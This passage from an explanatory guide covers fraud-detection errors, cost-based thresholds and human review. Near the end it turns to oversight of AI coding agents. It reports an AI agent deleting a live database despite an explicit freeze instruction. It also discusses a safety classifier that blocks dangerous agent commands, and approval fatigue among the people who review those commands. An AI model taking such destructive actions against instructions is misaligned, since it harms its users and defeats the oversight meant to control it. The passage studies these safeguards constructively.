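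The proof uses an example in which every applicant is good and one in ten has a certain trait. The model chooses only how much weight to give the trait in an applicant's favour, from zero to some maximum. If it had labels for everyone, the best weight would be zero. But a model that starts with any positive weight accepts only applicants with the trait, and because they all turn out well, retraining pushes the weight to its maximum. The system keeps rejecting the other 90% of applicants, who are also good, while every label it receives is a success.

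Fairness checks can fail in a similar way. A common one compares the share of good cases that the system accepts in two groups. If an analyst calculates that share only from labelled cases, it is 100% in both groups, because only accepted cases have labels. The measured gap is then always zero, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), by the same three researchers, points out.

### Releasing a few blocked payments

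The most direct remedy is to let some blocked cases through at random and see what happens. Manapat proposed this in the abstract for a 2015 talk, and in the 2018 talk he works through the arithmetic with numbers he calls "fake".

Out of 1,000,000 payments, 100,000 score above the blocking threshold of 50. The system releases a random 5% of these (5,000) and blocks the other 95,000.

| | Score below 50 | Score above 50 |
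|---|---|---|
| Payments | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Payments with a known outcome | 900,000 | 5,000 |
| Known to be legitimate | 890,000 | 1,000 |
| Known to be fraudulent | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Estimated fraud in the whole group | 10,000 | 80,000 |

Precision is the share of released payments that were fraudulent, which is 4,000 / 5,000 = 0.80. To estimate recall, the team counts each released payment 20 times, because it released one in 20. The 4,000 known frauds therefore count as 80,000, and recall is 80,000 / (80,000 + 10,000) = 0.89.

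Using the same method, the team estimates 20,000 false blocks, or about 2.2% of all legitimate payments. Without the released payments, the team would have known only that 10,000 frauds got through. Recall could have been anything from zero, if every blocked payment was legitimate, to 0.91, if every one was fraudulent.

The experiment also let through 4,000 frauds that the system would otherwise have stopped. Manapat suggests setting a budget for deliberately accepted fraud, such as $10,000 a month. If each fraud costs $100 and 80% of the released payments are fraudulent, that budget pays for about 125 releases a month, enough to estimate precision to within about 7 percentage points. A shop normally bears the loss from a disputed payment, so a processor that releases payments for its own measurements should have an agreement about who covers the losses.

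Buyers can ask a vendor whether it does this. Stripe's *How we built it*, from about 2023, states that Radar incorrectly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments, and the newer guide gives a figure below 0.05%. Neither explains how Stripe arrived at its number, but Stripe alters the score for a small subset of payments, which suggests that it collects such evidence.

Precision can also be poor when the rate of false blocks is low. *How we built it* puts fraud at about 1 in 1,000 payments. If that is the rate among attempted payments, a million attempts include about 1,000 frauds, and blocking 0.1% of the legitimate attempts produces about 1,000 false blocks. Even if Radar caught every fraud, about half of its blocks would be wrong.

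### Releasing fewer of the riskiest payments

A uniform 5% release rate wastes some of the budget. A payment that scores 100 is almost certainly fraudulent, so releasing it costs money and the team learns little. The choice between allowing and blocking a payment that scores 51 is much less clear, so the team learns much more from its outcome. Manapat therefore recommends a release probability that falls as the score rises, down to perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 at the top of the scale.

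The released payments are then no longer a fair sample of the blocked ones, because payments with low scores are over-represented. Weighting each released payment by 1/p, where p is its probability of being released, corrects for this. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. Each payment enters the data with probability p and counts as 1/p when it does, so its expected contribution is p × 1/p = 1, the same as if the system had released everything.

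Manapat illustrates the calculation with a handful of payments:

| Score | Chance of being allowed | Result | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | Allowed, legitimate | 1 |
| 45 | 1 | Allowed, fraudulent | 1 |
| 55 | 0.30 | Blocked, outcome unknown | – |
| Between 55 and 62 | 0.25 | Released, legitimate | 4 |
| 65 | 0.20 | Released, fraudulent | 5 |

At a threshold of 50, the payments above it have a total weight of 9, of which 5 is fraud, so precision is 5/9, or 0.56. The fraud in the table has a total weight of 6, so recall is 5/6, or 0.83. At a threshold of 62, the released legitimate payment falls below the threshold, so precision rises to 1 and recall stays at 0.83. The team has now evaluated a more lenient threshold without switching to it, which was impossible before. It can test other thresholds or new models on the same data, and it can use the same weights in training so that the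 next model still detects the fraud that this one blocks.

The method depends on the system recording each payment's release probability at the time of the decision. It also has three weaknesses.

Every case needs some chance of release. If a fixed rule blocks all payments from one country, weighting cannot make up for the missing outcomes, because each weight is one divided by the chance of release, which is zero for those payments. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that past human decisions rarely meet this requirement, since people always stop the cases they find obvious. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, need the same assumption for their weighted estimates, and warn that accuracy measured only on observed outcomes may be overstated.

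Very small release probabilities make the estimates unstable. A payment released with a chance of one in 10,000 counts as 10,000 payments. When Stripe calculated precision and recall over a moving 90-day window, single payments like this changed the results dramatically as they entered and left the window. A higher minimum probability gives steadier estimates but lets through more fraud.

The cases must also be independent. A thief whose card is declined may try it ten times in a row, and those ten payments are one event. Manapat solves this by releasing or blocking the whole checkout session.

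One advantage of releasing payments at random, rather than relying on human reviewers' decisions, is that factors missing from the records can't influence which payments are released. Suppose two payments have identical records. A reviewer phones both customers, approves the payment whose customer gives a convincing explanation and rejects the one whose customer doesn't answer. The approved payment turns out well, which makes all payments with that record look safe. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such hidden factors leads to misleading evaluations. It uses the example of bail, where only released defendants can show whether they return to court.

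### What later research adds

Manapat described what one company did. Later researchers have examined why random selection works, mostly in theory and simulation.

Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, studied insurance claims, where the cases that look least suspicious lack labels. An insurer establishes fraud only by investigating, and it usually investigates the claims with the highest predicted probability of fraud. They simulated claims with two characteristics that each raised the chance of fraud by the same amount. The usual strategy picked the same kind of claim every time, with both characteristics at their maximum. Such claims show the combined effect of the two characteristics but not how much each contributes, and after 1,000 investigations the estimates had settled on wrong values.

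Revelas and colleagues propose picking claims to investigate at random instead, with a probability proportional to the predicted chance of fraud. In the same simulation, this method recovered the true values. It selects more of the riskier claims because investigating a likely fraud saves the insurer money, whereas Stripe released fewer of the riskiest payments because releasing a likely fraud costs the shop money. In both designs, every case has some chance of getting a label. Revelas and colleagues only conjecture the conditions under which a strategy learns correctly, and they have not compared the strategies on real claims. That comparison would require claims that an insurer had investigated at random.

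Valdrighi and colleagues looked for a way to retrain a model without releasing any rejected cases. Their method uses the real label for each accepted case and a range of possible probabilities for each rejected one. It then chooses the model that performs best under the worst-case probabilities in those ranges. In a lending simulation with 400 rounds of retraining, this method came closer than any of the others compared to matching a model that had every label. Adding data from earlier versions of the model barely helped a method that learned only from accepted cases.

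However, the ranges depend on an assumption about how quickly the chance of repayment changes between similar applicants. The researchers acknowledge that accepted cases alone can't establish this rate when a fixed threshold decides who is accepted. In one experiment, they estimated it from a small set of applicants accepted at random. Their method may reduce the number of random releases an organisation needs, but it probably won't remove the need for them.

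### When releasing blocked cases is dangerous or unlawful

Releasing a blocked payment to check whether the block was wrong costs money. But a blocked command may destroy a database if released, and a bank can't pay someone on a sanctions list as a test. In these cases an organisation has to learn about its false blocks another way.

An organization can sometimes check whether a block was correct more safely than by letting the action through. Engineers can run a blocked command on a disposable copy of the database and see what it would have deleted. A payment company can ask a random share of blocked customers to confirm their identity with their bank. A customer who passes was probably legitimate, but one who gives up may be a thief or an honest person who lost patience, so counting those who pass gives a lower limit on the number of false blocks.

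The more general substitute is expert review of a random sample of blocks. *TxBench* (2026), a dataset of attacks on smart contracts (programs that hold and move money on a blockchain), shows how to organise such a review. Its makers first used fixed rules to label transactions as attacks or as legitimate. One of them then reviewed 100 of each kind, mixed together with the labels hidden, and confirmed the labels of 98 attacks and all 100 legitimate transactions. At least a week later, the same reviewer read 40 of the 200 again without seeing the first verdicts.

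The reviewer's second reading matched the first in only 35 of the 40 cases. That inconsistency is much larger than the error rate being tested, so a single reading by one person can't establish whether the rate is 1% or several times as high. The sample size also limits precision, because zero errors in 100 legitimate transactions is compatible with an error rate of up to 3.7%.

Reviewers should see a mixture of blocked and allowed cases, without the score or the decision. If they know the system blocked every case, they will tend to find reasons to agree with it. The sample of blocked cases has to come from all blocks, because a sample of only the odd-looking ones can't show how often blocks are wrong overall.

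Expert verdicts can also fill gaps in the training data. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) combines available outcomes with the judgements on which experts are consistent. In one set of its simulations, the outcome is known only if a person decides that a case needs a response, as at real child-maltreatment hotlines. The combination predicted best in every scenario except the method's own failure mode. The method's obvious weakness is a mistake that all the experts share.

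### Why appeals undercount errors

An organisation can use justified appeals to identify blocked cases that were errors, but it may miss most errors because the people affected never complain. A shopper whose card is declined can use another card. Someone whose email went into a spam filter may not know that the message existed. A person who has lost a benefit may be ill, unable to understand the letter, or convinced that appealing is useless.

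Suppose a system blocks 1,000 people, 200 of them wrongly. If 10% of the wrongly blocked people and 2% of the other 800 appeal, there are 20 appeals from the first group and 16 from the second. If 18 of the 20 and 2 of the 16 succeed, there are 20 reversals in total.

The organisation could report that it reversed 2% of its blocks (20 out of 1,000) or 56% of the appeals (20 out of 36). Neither figure is close to the true share of false blocks, which is 20%. To correct either figure, the organisation would need to know how often wrongly blocked people appeal, which it can't observe.

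People who appeal are also likely to have more time, more money at stake or more confidence with forms than those who don't. If a team retrains its model on successful appeals, the model will improve for the kind of people who appeal and stay the same for everyone else, including the people a false block hurts most.

Appeals can't arrive until people have a way to make them. On Pix, an account identifier can carry a fraud marker, and *PixSim* notes that these markers could be contested and removed starting in September 2026.

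Appeals can still alert a team to problems. In Manapat's example, the first sign of trouble comes ten days after the launch, when a business complains that the system is blocking customers the business knows to be good. A sudden rise in appeals is a reason to investigate, and their content often shows what went wrong. A low number of appeals is much weaker evidence that the system is working well. To estimate how many wrongful blocks go unappealed, a team can draw a random sample of blocked people who did not appeal, review their cases as though they had, and contact them where that is safe.

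### Wrong labels

Allowed cases have gaps in their labels too. *42% of Scam Victims Who Report to Banks Recover Every Dollar* (2026), from the payments news outlet PYMNTS, compares victims who told their bank about a scam with victims who reported it elsewhere. The bank may never hear about the second group, in which case its records show their payments as legitimate. *PixSim* adds that the fraud claims banks accept may differ from unreported fraud and rejected claims in size, type and delay, so a model trained on accepted claims may be worst at detecting the kinds of fraud that victims seldom report.

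Other labels are false. For example, a customer may buy something, receive it and then tell the bank that someone else used the card. According to PYMNTS's *False Claims Take a Bigger Share of Fraud Dollars* (2026), false claims made up 4.5% of fraud dollars in its survey, roughly double their share a year earlier. Their share of labels, rather than dollars, could be higher or lower.

When fraud is rare, even a small rate of false claims greatly distorts a model's measured performance. Suppose that a million allowed payments include 1,000 real frauds, that 200 of the victims never notice, and that 0.05% of honest payments, or about 500, lead to a false claim. The records then show 1,300 frauds, of which 800 are real. A model that flagged exactly the 1,000 real frauds would appear to have a precision of 80% and a recall of 62% (800 out of 1,300), and a team that trusted these figures might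 spend months trying to fix it.

A false claim is a wrong label if the system is meant to stop thieves from using stolen cards, but a correct one if it is meant to avoid the cost of disputes, because the shop loses the money whether or not the claim is true. Mixing the two purposes is risky because the person making a false claim is the real cardholder, often with a real address and an ordinary history. A model trained on these labels to detect stolen cards may start to flag ordinary customers.

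*The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* explains that biased labels are impossible to identify from recorded data alone, because a difference between two groups may be real or may come from the labels. More data of the same kind won't help, so somebody has to investigate a sample of cases independently, for example by checking delivery records or calling the customer.

That sample should include both disputed and undisputed payments. Fraud is so rare among undisputed payments that a random hundred would probably contain none. The team can therefore pick high-scoring ones more often and weight each sampled payment by one divided by its chance of selection, as Stripe did with the payments it released. If 30 of 100 randomly chosen disputes turn out to be false claims, about 30% of the fraud labels are wrong for a system meant to catch stolen cards, and the team should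 correct its error rates before using them to set a threshold.

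## Setting the thresholds for allowing, blocking and reviewing

Once a team has labels it can trust, it can decide which scores should lead to allowing, blocking or reviewing a case. It starts with the base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful, because when harm is rare, even a system that looks accurate may block mostly legitimate cases.

### When harm is rare

Suppose that 1 payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. A system catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the legitimate payments, a share known as the false-positive rate. A million payments then turn out like this:

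| | Fraudulent | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| All payments | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Blocked | 900 | 4,995 |

Of the 5,895 blocked payments, 900 were fraudulent, so precision is about 15% and the other 85% of blocked payments were legitimate. Catching every fraudulent payment at the same false-positive rate would raise precision only to 17%. To reach 90% precision with the same recall, the team would have to cut the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 0.01%.

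*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) argues that when computer break-ins are rare, the share of alarms that are real depends much more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate. Its example is a small office network that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them from intrusions. If detection software flags all 20 and raises a false alarm on about 1 in 100,000 of the other records, two-thirds of its alarms are real. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real. Lowering the detection rate from 100% to 70%, with the false-alarm rate at 1 in 100,000, reduces the share of real alarms from 66% to 58%.

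Axelsson worried that a security officer who saw too many false alarms would start to ignore every alarm. A false alarm that triggers an automatic block is worse, because the block takes effect whether or not anyone believes the alarm.

A vendor's reported precision also depends on the share of fraud in its test set. If half the payments in that set were fraudulent, the system above would have a precision of 99%. A buyer should therefore ask for recall and the false-positive rate, and use them with its own base rate to calculate precision.

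### Thresholds from costs

A precision of 15% can still be good enough if false blocks cost little. Suppose a false allow costs 100 and a false block costs 5. The system above prevents losses of 90,000, and its false blocks cost about 25,000, so it is worth running. If a false block costs 20, the total cost of false blocks rises to 99,900, and the shop would do better to switch the system off.

The same comparison works for a single case. Let p be the probability that the case is harmful, A the cost of a false allow and B the cost of a false block. Allowing the case costs pA on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p)B. Without reviewers, the system should block when the first figure is larger, which means when

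p > B / (A + B)

With A = 100 and B = 20, the threshold is 20/120, or 16.7%. The system should therefore block a payment with a 20% chance of being fraudulent, even though it is probably legitimate. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the general rule and explains that it can be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. Choosing the action with the lowest expected cost, instead of the most likely label, is called cost-sensitive classification.

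Now add a reviewer who costs R = 4 per case and is always right. The system should allow a case when pA is less than R, and block it when (1 − p)B is less than R:

- allow below R/A = 4/100 = 4%
- block above 1 − R/B = 1 − 4/20 = 80%
- review everything in between

| Probability of harm | Cost of allowing | Cost of blocking | Cost of review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 19.6 | 4 | Allow |
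| 10% | 10 | 18 | 4 | Review |
| 50% | 50 | 10 | 4 | Review |
| 90% | 90 | 2 | 4 | Block |

The review band is lopsided because a false allow (A) costs five times as much as a false block (B). The band disappears if a review costs more than AB / (A + B), which is 16.7 here.

*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea of sending doubtful cases elsewhere to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the optimum rule, which treats both kinds of error as equally costly. If an error costs 1 and a review costs c, the system sends a case to review whenever p lies between c and 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the example of c = 0.2, which gives a band from 20% to 80%. The formulas above give the same band when A = B = 1.

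### Reviewers who make mistakes

Real reviewers make mistakes, and those mistakes cost as much as the system's. Suppose the reviewer catches 90% of harmful cases and clears 95% of legitimate ones. The expected cost of a review is then

4 + p × 10% × 100 + (1 − p) × 5% × 20 = 5 + 9p

Allowing costs less than review when the probability of harm is below 5/91, or about 5.5%, and blocking costs less when it is above 15/29, or about 52%. The review band therefore shrinks from 4–80% to 5.5–52%. Most of the change is at the top, because missing one harmful case in ten costs more when most cases are harmful. If the reviewer caught only half the harmful cases and cleared 80% of the legitimate ones, the band would run only from about 15% to 18%, and the organisation could do without review. The next section covers how well reviewers do in practice.

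Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, tested the same reasoning on a model that predicts which days the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. They set the cost of a missed warm day at 100, a false alarm at 3 and a review at 1. With a simulated perfect reviewer, the cost per day was 0.416 under Chow's rule, 0.596 under the best policy without review and 1 when every day was reviewed. They also show that sending cases to a reviewer raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on those cases. Under one of their policies, the model was right on 93% of the days sent for review, so a reviewer who was right 90% of the time made the final decisions less accurate than no review.

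The band may also contain more cases than reviewers can handle. Yu and colleagues prove that reviewers should then get the cases where review saves the most money. In the payment example, those are the cases near 16.7%, where allowing and blocking cost the same, rather than those near 50%. A simple way to apply this is to raise R in the formula until the queue is short enough. With a perfect reviewer, raising R from 4 to 10 narrows the band to 10–50%.

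Organisations that can't agree on what an error costs can set a limit on each kind of error instead. One policy tested in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026), a study of payment fraud, allows at most 2% fraud among approved payments and at most 5% legitimate payments among blocked ones.

These limits are averages, so a system can meet them and still make bad decisions near the threshold. If a system blocks 900 payments with a 99% chance of fraud and 100 payments with a 60% chance, about 95% of its blocks are right. But about 40 of the 100 less certain blocks are wrong, and under the cost formula with a perfect reviewer, all 100 should have gone to a person. A team that uses error limits should also check the error rate just inside each threshold.

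### Scores that mean what they appear to mean

All these thresholds assume that the score is a calibrated probability, meaning that about 4 in 100 of the cases scored at 4% turn out to be harmful. Many scores rank cases sensibly but aren't calibrated, and applying the thresholds to them can send the wrong cases to review.

Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 payments a 3% chance of being fraudulent, so the system allows them all, but 9% are fraudulent. The frauds cost 9,000, while a perfect reviewer could have checked every payment for 4,000. When Yu and colleagues tested a deliberately overconfident model, Chow's rule cost 1.478 a day, more than reviewing everything. Replacing the model's own confidence with a separately trained estimate of its error rate reduced the cost to 0.566.

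To check calibration, a team groups past cases by score and compares the average score in each group with the share that turned out to be harmful. *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026) notes that random forests, which combine many decision trees, are often miscalibrated. It corrects their scores with two standard methods, fitted to separate validation data. One fits an S-shaped curve that converts scores to probabilities. The other, isotonic regression, replaces each score with the rate of harm among cases with similar scores, while preserving the order of the cases. The team can check or correct scores in the blocked range only with outcomes from payments it released at random.

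A system that never changes its thresholds needs good calibration only near them. If it blocks every case that scores above 80%, it will block a case whether the score is 88% or 96%. But *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that a score calibrated at one threshold may be very unreliable elsewhere, so the team would have to recalibrate before moving the threshold.

The lower threshold is usually harder to check because harmful cases are scarce there. A sample of 1,000 cases around the 4% mark should contain about 40 harmful ones, which is only enough to estimate the true rate as between roughly 3% and 5%. Yu and colleagues had to estimate risks near 1% from 1,195 days of data and concluded that they needed a longer record.

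Calibration also depends on the base rate. Real data contain so little fraud that developers often raise its share in the training data. Elkan gives a formula for correcting the resulting probabilities. A score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. If half the training cases were fraudulent but the real rate is 1 in 1,000, the team multiplies those odds by 1/999, which gives about 0.004, or a probability of 0.4%. The system should therefore allow a payment that the uncorrected score suggested blocking. The correction assumes that only the frequency of fraud has changed since training, so it fails when fraudsters change their methods.

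Retraining can also change what a raw score means. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes a method from Cisco that converts each new model's scores to a fixed scale based on the false-positive rate. A converted score of 0.5 always means that 1 in 1,000 legitimate cases would score as high or higher. Thresholds for blocking, alerting and escalating can then stay the same when the model changes. The conversion needs only legitimate examples, which are easier to collect than new attacks, but measuring a false-positive rate of 0.1% to within a quarter of its value takes about 64,000 of them.

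On a public set of card payments, Berlin's threshold for a 0.1% false-positive rate produced an actual rate of 0.1005% and caught 83% of the fraud. At that dataset's base rate, about 59% of blocks would be correct. If fraud became ten times rarer, the false-positive rate would stay the same, but only about 13% of blocks would be correct. A fixed false-positive rate makes the number of false blocks predictable, but the team still has to decide whether the blocks stop enough fraud to justify the false ones.

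Finally, a calibrated score is a poor guide to cases unlike any in the model's training data. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish these novel cases from ambiguous ones, where the known facts fit either answer. Chow's rule catches ambiguous cases but can miss novel ones, because the model may give a wrong answer a high score. When Yu and colleagues applied their river model to ten other measuring stations, it was wrong on 34% to 83% of days, depending on the station, but Chow's rule sent only 8% to 36% of days to review. A separate check, which compared each day's measurements with the training data, flagged every day at every station, so nothing was automated. Assuming the reviewer made no mistakes, this was still the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations.

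### Costs the formula misses

The operator usually sets A and B, and tends to count only its own losses. A welfare agency that wrongly stops a payment may lose only the cost of a phone call and a correction, while the family loses its rent money. If the agency counts 20 for a false block and the true cost to everyone is 200, the threshold for blocking without review should be 67% rather than 16.7%. With a perfect reviewer, it should be 98% rather than 80%. The people affected seldom help set these numbers, so someone outside the team that runs the system should check them. In some areas, the law lets software approve a case but not deny it.

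The right value of A depends on the size of the payment, so a $10 payment and a $1,000 one need different values. Elkan recommends writing down the gain or loss from each of the four outcomes, measured from the position before the decision. In Elkan's example, refusing a fraudulent payment gains $20, refusing a legitimate one loses $20, approving a fraudulent one loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. A is the difference between refusing and approving a fraudulent payment, and B is the difference between approving and refusing a legitimate one. The resulting blocking threshold is 40% for a $10 payment, 15% for $100 and 4% for $1,000.

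*FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes a system in use at Amazon that decides which orders to investigate from the price, the probability of fraud, the profit margin, the cost of an investigation and the cost of annoying an honest customer. A cruder rule would multiply the price by the probability of fraud and investigate the order if the result exceeded a fixed sum. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos reject that rule because almost every expensive order would be investigated, delaying honest customers. With a 10% margin, $5 for an investigation and $10 for the annoyance (invented figures), their formula leads to an investigation when the probability of fraud is above 13% for a $500 order and 10% for a $5,000 order. With a fixed sum of $64, the cruder rule would put those thresholds at 13% and 1.3%.

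However, the formula of Butler and colleagues is this lenient only because it treats the profit on an honest order as lost whenever someone investigates it. If the customer waits and then buys anyway, the tolerable risk on the $5,000 order falls to about 0.3%. A shop that uses such a formula should therefore measure how many honest customers still buy after a review.

Counting errors without weighing them by amount can also hide large losses. In one set of European card payments that Deng studied, fraud's share of the money approved was about three times its share of the number of payments approved.

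The formula treats each case separately, but the same person may be blocked repeatedly. If each payment has an independent 0.5% chance of being falsely blocked, a customer who makes 100 payments a year has a 39% chance of at least one false block. In practice, errors tend to cluster because whatever made one payment look suspicious, such as a foreign card, is still there the next time. A second or third block may also do more damage than the first. If the third false block in a month costs 100 because the customer leaves for good, the threshold for that customer with a perfect reviewer should rise from 80% to 96%. An allow list like Stripe's also helps.

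A customer who is wrongly blocked may be blocked elsewhere too if other companies use the same software. Ghanem (2026) warns in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article on AI in software security, that errors become systemic when many decision-makers rely on one model. A false block that costs 20 when the customer can go to another shop costs much more when every shop declines the same card.

**Irreversible harm.** If allowing a command could destroy data worth 1,000,000 and a perfect review costs 4, the system should allow the command only when the chance of harm is below 4 in a million. Few organisations could collect enough cases to show that a score is accurate at that level, so it is safer to require approval for such commands or make their effects reversible.

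### Milder actions than a block

Many systems have options between allowing and blocking. Stripe's fraud rules, for example, can request 3DS authentication, in which the cardholder's bank checks the customer's identity.

Suppose an identity check stops 80% of thieves, and 5% of honest customers give up, at a cost of 20 each. The check then costs 20p + (1 − p), or 1 + 19p. Combined with the imperfect reviewer from earlier, it changes the cheapest action as follows:

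| Probability of harm | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.2% | Allow | Allow |
| 1.2% to 5.5% | Allow | Identity check |
| 5.5% to 40% | Review | Identity check |
| 40% to 52% | Review | Review |
| Above 52% | Block | Block |

The check handles most cases in the review band and catches some fraud that the system used to allow. Both percentages need to be measured regularly, since thieves may learn to pass the check.

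Delaying a decision helps when more evidence is likely to arrive soon. Suppose a login has a 10% chance of being an attack, and within an hour 60% of attackers but only 5% of honest users do something else suspicious. The probability of an attack rises to 57% if that happens and falls to 4.5% if it doesn't. Both values are outside the imperfect reviewer's thresholds of 5.5% and 52%, so nobody has to review the login. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for a similar reason. Acting on every alarm is costly when few users are hackers, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless.

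A temporary hold stops the action immediately and expires unless someone renews it. This limits how long a false block can last, even if the person affected never complains. A hold of a few days is mild for a shopper, but not for someone waiting for a benefit payment. The length of the hold also has to suit the threat, because an attacker can wait out a hold that always ends after an hour.

### Actions approved in advance

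Some decisions can't wait for a person. If a computer is sending stolen files out of the company, the files may be gone before anyone reads the alert. Ghanem proposes that an accountable person define an "action envelope" in advance, a set of actions that the system may take at once, with limits on each. The actions must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate, and people audit a sample of them afterwards. The system needs approval for any action outside the envelope, even when there is no time to get it.

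Ghanem weighs five properties of an action: how much harm an error would do, how easily someone can undo it, how little time there is, whether an independent check exists, and whether an adversary can influence the inputs. Reversibility matters most, because it "converts an error into a cost". Under this scheme, a system may block a source of traffic by itself if the block expires automatically. It may disconnect a live server by itself only if someone has tested automatic restoration; otherwise a person has to approve. Only people may change the envelope.

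Ghanem illustrates the need for such limits with a 2025 trial of a coding platform, in which an AI agent deleted a live database despite an explicit instruction to freeze all changes. The data was recovered from a snapshot. The vendor then separated test data from live data, improved its tools for undoing changes and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. These measures limit what an agent can destroy, even if it ignores an instruction or makes a mistake.

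Ghanem acknowledges that the scheme is an argument, not a tested method. Its detailed rules are looser than its principle because they also let a system take an irreversible action if an independent check exists and there is no time for review. This is risky for actions like deleting a database, since the check may be wrong too. Requiring reversibility in every case would be safer.

An envelope also needs a limit on the number of actions, because a mistaken one-hour block does little harm to a business if it affects one customer but stops all sales if it affects every customer. Ghanem includes rate limits for this reason. A team could, for instance, let the system place up to 50 one-hour holds each hour and require a person's approval for any more.

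## Handling exceptions through review, appeals and fallback

A review band protects people only if somebody is available to take the cases that fall into it. An organisation has to decide in advance which cases leave the automatic path, who takes them, what that person sees, how long they have, and what happens if nobody decides in time. An invented payment company might answer like this:

| Reason for the exception | Who decides | What they see | Time limit | If nobody decides in time |
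|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain score | Fraud reviewer | Customer's history and phone number | 1 hour | Allow or block, whichever costs less on average |
| Unlike past cases | Fraud specialist | What is unusual, and the closest past cases | 4 hours | Block and suggest another way to pay |
| Payment above $5,000 | Senior reviewer | History, phone number and delivery details | Same day | Keep holding and tell the customer |
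| Customer objects | Someone who took no part in the first decision | Reason for the block and the customer's evidence | 2 days | Lift the block if the amount is small |
| System returns no score | Backup rule | Amount and customer's history | None | Allow below $50, hold the rest |

The last column is easy to leave blank while reviewers are keeping up. If it is left blank, whatever the software does on a timeout becomes the policy.

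A person reviews large payments because errors on them cost more, but the system may be just as accurate on large payments as on small ones. If the reviewer is less accurate than the system, review makes the most expensive decisions worse.

### When the queue fills up

Suppose the company handles 10,000 payments a day and refers 4.5% of them to ten reviewers. Each reviewer can decide 50 cases in an eight-hour day, so the team can decide 500 cases a day and receives 450. The waits below come from a standard queueing formula, which assumes that cases arrive at random and that review times vary a good deal.

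| Share referred | Cases a day | Average wait for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0% | 400 | 2 minutes |
| 4.5% | 450 | 6 minutes |
| 4.9% | 490 | 45 minutes |
| 5.5% | 550 | Grows by about 48 minutes every day |

A slight upward drift in scores could raise the referral rate from 4.5% to 5.5%, or from 450 to 550 cases a day, which is 22% more work for reviewers. If the team can review 500 cases a day, the backlog grows by 50 a day. After 20 working days, 1,000 cases are waiting and a new one takes two working days to reach a reviewer. If referrals then fall back to 450 a day, the team needs another 20 working days to catch up.

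The reviewers may respond by hurrying. To decide 55 cases a day instead of 50, each reviewer only has to cut the average time per case from 9.6 minutes to 8.7. The queue then stays short, so nobody notices a problem until the errors show up, possibly months later.

Narrowing the review band is safer, as in the previous section. With the same costs (100 for a false allow, 20 for a false block, 4 for a review), a perfect reviewer saves 2 on a payment with a 6% chance of fraud and about 12.7 on one with a 16.7% chance. If the system has to allow 50 cases a day without review, the company loses an extra 100 a day if those cases are at 6%, and about 630 if they are at 16.7%.

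Allowing every payment when the review queue is full is dangerous if outsiders can fill it. A fraud ring that discovers the rule can fill the queue with hundreds of doubtful payments, then send the valuable ones. Limiting referrals per account or card helps, and so does holding large payments however long the queue is.

### Approving an AI agent's commands

Handling exceptions this way assumes that a person improves the decision. Some of the most direct evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user to approve commands before running them. In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, checks the commands and blocks those it judges unsafe. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the built-in default on every plan.

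Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The published counts give the full breakdown:

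| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both a person and the classifier to approve every command would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 (89.6%), about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is approval fatigue, in which people asked to approve one harmless request after another stop reading what they approve.

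In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure proves little by itself, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. The decline within sessions is much better evidence. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, which suggests that they do read plans. (They may reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, so the 39% doesn't show that they are good at spotting danger.)

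Without an automatic check, there is often no check at all, because many users avoid permission prompts. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. In a study reported in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking.

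*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) argues that repeated clicks on "allow" may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline, and shouldn't count as evidence that the user wants the system to make the same choice in future. A team that builds its allow list from past approvals may therefore automate decisions that users didn't carefully consider.

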